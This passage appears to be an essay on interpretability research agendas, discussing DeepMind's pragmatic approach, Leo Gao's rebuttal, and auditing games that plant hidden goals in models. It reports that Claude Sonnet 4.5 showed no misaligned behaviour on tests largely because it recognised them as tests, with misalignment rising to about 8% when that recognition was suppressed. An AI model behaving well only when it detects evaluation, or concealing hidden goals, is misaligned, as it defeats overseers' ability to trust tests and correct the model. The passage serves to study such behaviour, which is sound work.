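Finding a problem requires much less coverage than ruling one out. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), in which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained why it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering, gives an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in an existing set of tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

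The researchers derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and could not fully explain the mechanism. The result still showed that the original 0% was wrong, but it did not establish 8% as the correct figure, because the subtraction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested.

Google DeepMind proposes judging interpretability by tasks like this instead of by reconstruction error. For example, researchers who claim to understand why a model deceives a user should be able to predict a small change to the prompt that would stop the deception. Judged this way, SAEs did no better than the simple direction in the Sonnet case and did poorly on several other tasks where the team had expected them to help, although they were good at finding things nobody was looking for.

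Leo Gao defended the older goal that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that the field was still making progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits, and that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. One reader objected that no person could keep in mind all the detail a model has absorbed from the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* also criticises the newer approach, arguing that researchers who pursue both understanding and better task scores tend to put the scores first, and may adopt tools whose explanations nobody can trace back to the model.

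These positions differ more on which research to fund than on what current explanations can establish. None of them supports using current coverage of any model to rule out a harmful mechanism.

A search that finds no hidden goal in a model could count as some evidence that there is none if the search method has been tested on models known to have one. Google DeepMind describes an experiment in which one team trained a hidden goal into a model and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to find it. If a method found 90% of such planted goals and never raised a false alarm, a search that found nothing would lower the odds of a hidden goal by a factor of ten, which is the largest reduction the sceptics thought likely in 2023. But this holds only if goals that arise by themselves are as easy to find as planted ones. The sceptics also doubted that anyone could arrange a fair test,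 because simple training might plant goals that are too easy to find, while a team free to use any method could hide them better than a real scheming model would.
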